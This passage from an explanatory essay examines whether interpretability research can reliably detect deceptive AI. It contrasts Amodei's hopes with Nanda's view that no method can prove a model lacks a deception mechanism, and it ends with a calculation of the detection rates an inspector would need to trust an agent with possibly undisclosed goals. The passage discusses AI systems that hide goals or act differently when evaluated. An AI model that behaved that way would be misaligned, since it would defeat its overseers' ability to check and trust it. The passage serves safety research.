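Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the optimistic case in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He points out that people can learn that a model is open to jailbreaks, inputs that get past its safeguards, only by finding one that works. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and determine what dangerous knowledge the model has. He adds that AI systems are kept out of settings where a few mistakes could do great harm because they are opaque.

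Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks that neither behavioural tests nor interpretability can show that a network has no mechanism for deception. He used to have more faith in interpretability, because a deceptive system can write whatever people want to read, and faking its internal computation seemed much harder. But networks store overlapping features, the tools make errors, and nobody knows how to prove that such a mechanism is absent. An inspector who doesn't find one might have missed it, and it is unclear whether she would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule it out.

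Nanda first presented *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* as a reply to the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable path, but later corrected this because Amodei's essay does not explicitly make that claim. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Amodei describes what better tools might make possible, while Nanda predicts that current lines of research won't deliver high reliability for systems far more capable than people. His rough standard for high reliability is a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and he expects behavioural methods to fall short of it too.

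One commenter replied that an inspector who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part as a safe replacement, leaving out whatever might hide in the rest. Another objected that current reconstructions can carry more information than people realise, such as in the exact strength of each feature, and that many individually understandable parts could still combine in unexpected ways. The results on crosscoder fidelity suggest a more immediate problem, which is that the understood part may not work well enough to use.

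Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision of interpretability is probably dead. In a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda says that neither interpretability nor anything else will be able to guarantee that a system isn't deceptive. He still opposes cutting investment in interpretability. He favours a portfolio of methods and has become enthusiastic about simple probes.

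In December 2025, Nanda explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team had given up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of work it can test on current models. One of his examples was Anthropic's study of evaluation awareness, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

Anthropic's release reports in 2026 also combine automated audits, steering and readings of the models' internals. This mix of methods is consistent with Amodei's essay, which was about future tools.

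The inspector can justify accepting the deal described earlier with a search that catches 60% of undisclosed goals. If the loss from a broken agreement were 3,000 instead of 30, she could accept only if the probability of an undisclosed goal were below about 0.07%. To lower the probability that far from 10%, she would need a search that catches more than 99% of such goals, and nobody has demonstrated a detection rate that high on a large language model.
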